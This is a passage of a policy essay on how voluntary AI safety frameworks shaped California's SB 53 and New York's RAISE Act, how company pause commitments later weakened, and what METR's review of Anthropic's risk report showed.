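In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder replacement, SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, saying that it would formalize what the company and many of its competitors already did. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds and change their frameworks later if they publish and explain the changes.

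New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. It takes effect in January 2027.

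In both states, politicians considered a stricter bill but settled for one closer to what companies were already doing. Hubinger was right that governments would base laws on company policies, and Campos was right that they would accept a version that left the difficult decisions to companies. The policies gave a governor who wanted to avoid strict rules a ready alternative, but the governor may have wanted to avoid such rules for other reasons, such as keeping AI companies in the state.

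### Promises that became weaker

Campos had asked for an example, from any industry, of a weak voluntary framework that became substantially stronger within five years. Anthropic has since weakened the promise in its policy that would be hardest for it to keep. A later reader of Hubinger's essay compared the wording of the policy's first two versions. In the first, Anthropic said that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such risks. In the second, it said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to, because its own models would then add little to the danger. The second version therefore contained a stronger form of the white knight clause that Campos had objected to.

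The third version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop development, whatever competitors did, whenever the company's safeguards fell short. Anthropic now separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Karnofsky, who had joined the company, said in an interview that promising to pause whatever others did "was never the intent". That is hard to reconcile with the wording of the first version. But Christiano and Karnofsky had both said in 2023 that voluntary policies would not be enough without regulation, and one of the main reasons they are not enough is that companies fear being overtaken by competitors.

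In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies have such clauses, one careless developer can give all the others grounds to lower their standards.

Other promises took longer to keep than their supporters had hoped. One reader, looking back at *RSPs are pauses done right* in early 2025, noted that Anthropic had still not set out its requirements for ASL-4. The same reader saw no likely way for 80% of companies to have reasonable policies soon, and doubted that American law would enforce them. California and New York enacted laws within the year, so the reader was partly wrong about the law, but neither law would have stopped Anthropic from changing its promise. California's SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when the company did so.

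These changes make displacement more worrying. Suppose lawmakers passed a weaker law in 2025 partly because companies had promised to pause. If the companies then withdrew that promise, the public would have lost both the stricter law and most of the protection that had replaced it. In the formula above, p would fall after the policies had already lowered the chance of a strict law. This can happen more easily with a voluntary measure than with an imperfect law, which stays in force until legislators repeal it.

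The policies have nevertheless given outsiders something to check. On 20 October 2026 METR, whose earlier work had helped define these policies, published a review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report. In that part, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Limited capability is a poor reason for long-term confidence, since Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. Campos had argued similarly in 2023 that a company can't show a system is safe if it doesn't understand the system well.

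The review also partly supports Christiano, who had predicted that published policies would let outsiders judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and give them something specific to press for. METR did judge them, and anyone who wants stricter law can now cite its findings. But a reviewer that cannot delay a release can only tell the company and the public what is wrong. What lawmakers do with the review will determine whether it leads to law or merely reassures people that somebody is checking.

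### Why one history is not enough

Defenders can point out that companies published policies, other companies copied them, and governments then made parts of them compulsory, roughly as Hubinger predicted. Critics can point out that the American laws mostly hold companies to rules they wrote themselves, and that stricter bills failed. These events fit both accounts, which differ over what would have happened without the policies. California might have passed nothing, or Newsom might have signed SB 1047 because no milder model for a law was available.

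The timing of events can't show whether company policies weakened the laws or helped them pass, because too many other things changed at once. AI models became far more capable, companies spent more on lobbying, and American politicians grew more worried about competition with China. Any of these could have weakened the laws even if company policies had no effect. Public alarm about AI was also growing, which could by itself have led to the laws that did pass.

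Comparing different harms helps a little. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for dealing with users who talk about suicide. Frontier safety policies hardly covered that danger, so California evidently didn't need them to regulate AI. But families had blamed chatbots for the deaths of teenagers, which put legislators under a kind of pressure that a possible future catastrophe does not. A fairer comparison would need two dangers that worried the public equally, only one of which companies had promised to control.

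There is more evidence on whether criticism led companies to adopt no policy. The number of companies committed to a safety policy grew from one to 16 within eight months of the argument between Hubinger and Campos, and none is known to have given up its policy because critics called it inadequate. Companies that weakened their promises cited competitors, not critics. Campos had also said that companies should instead describe their policies honestly as insufficient and support stricter rules. The carbon-tax experiments suggest that describing a partial measure as insufficient reduces support for it only slightly. Raimi (2021) reviews ways to encourage small climate-friendly steps without weakening support for policy, and likewise recommends describing the steps' effects accurately.
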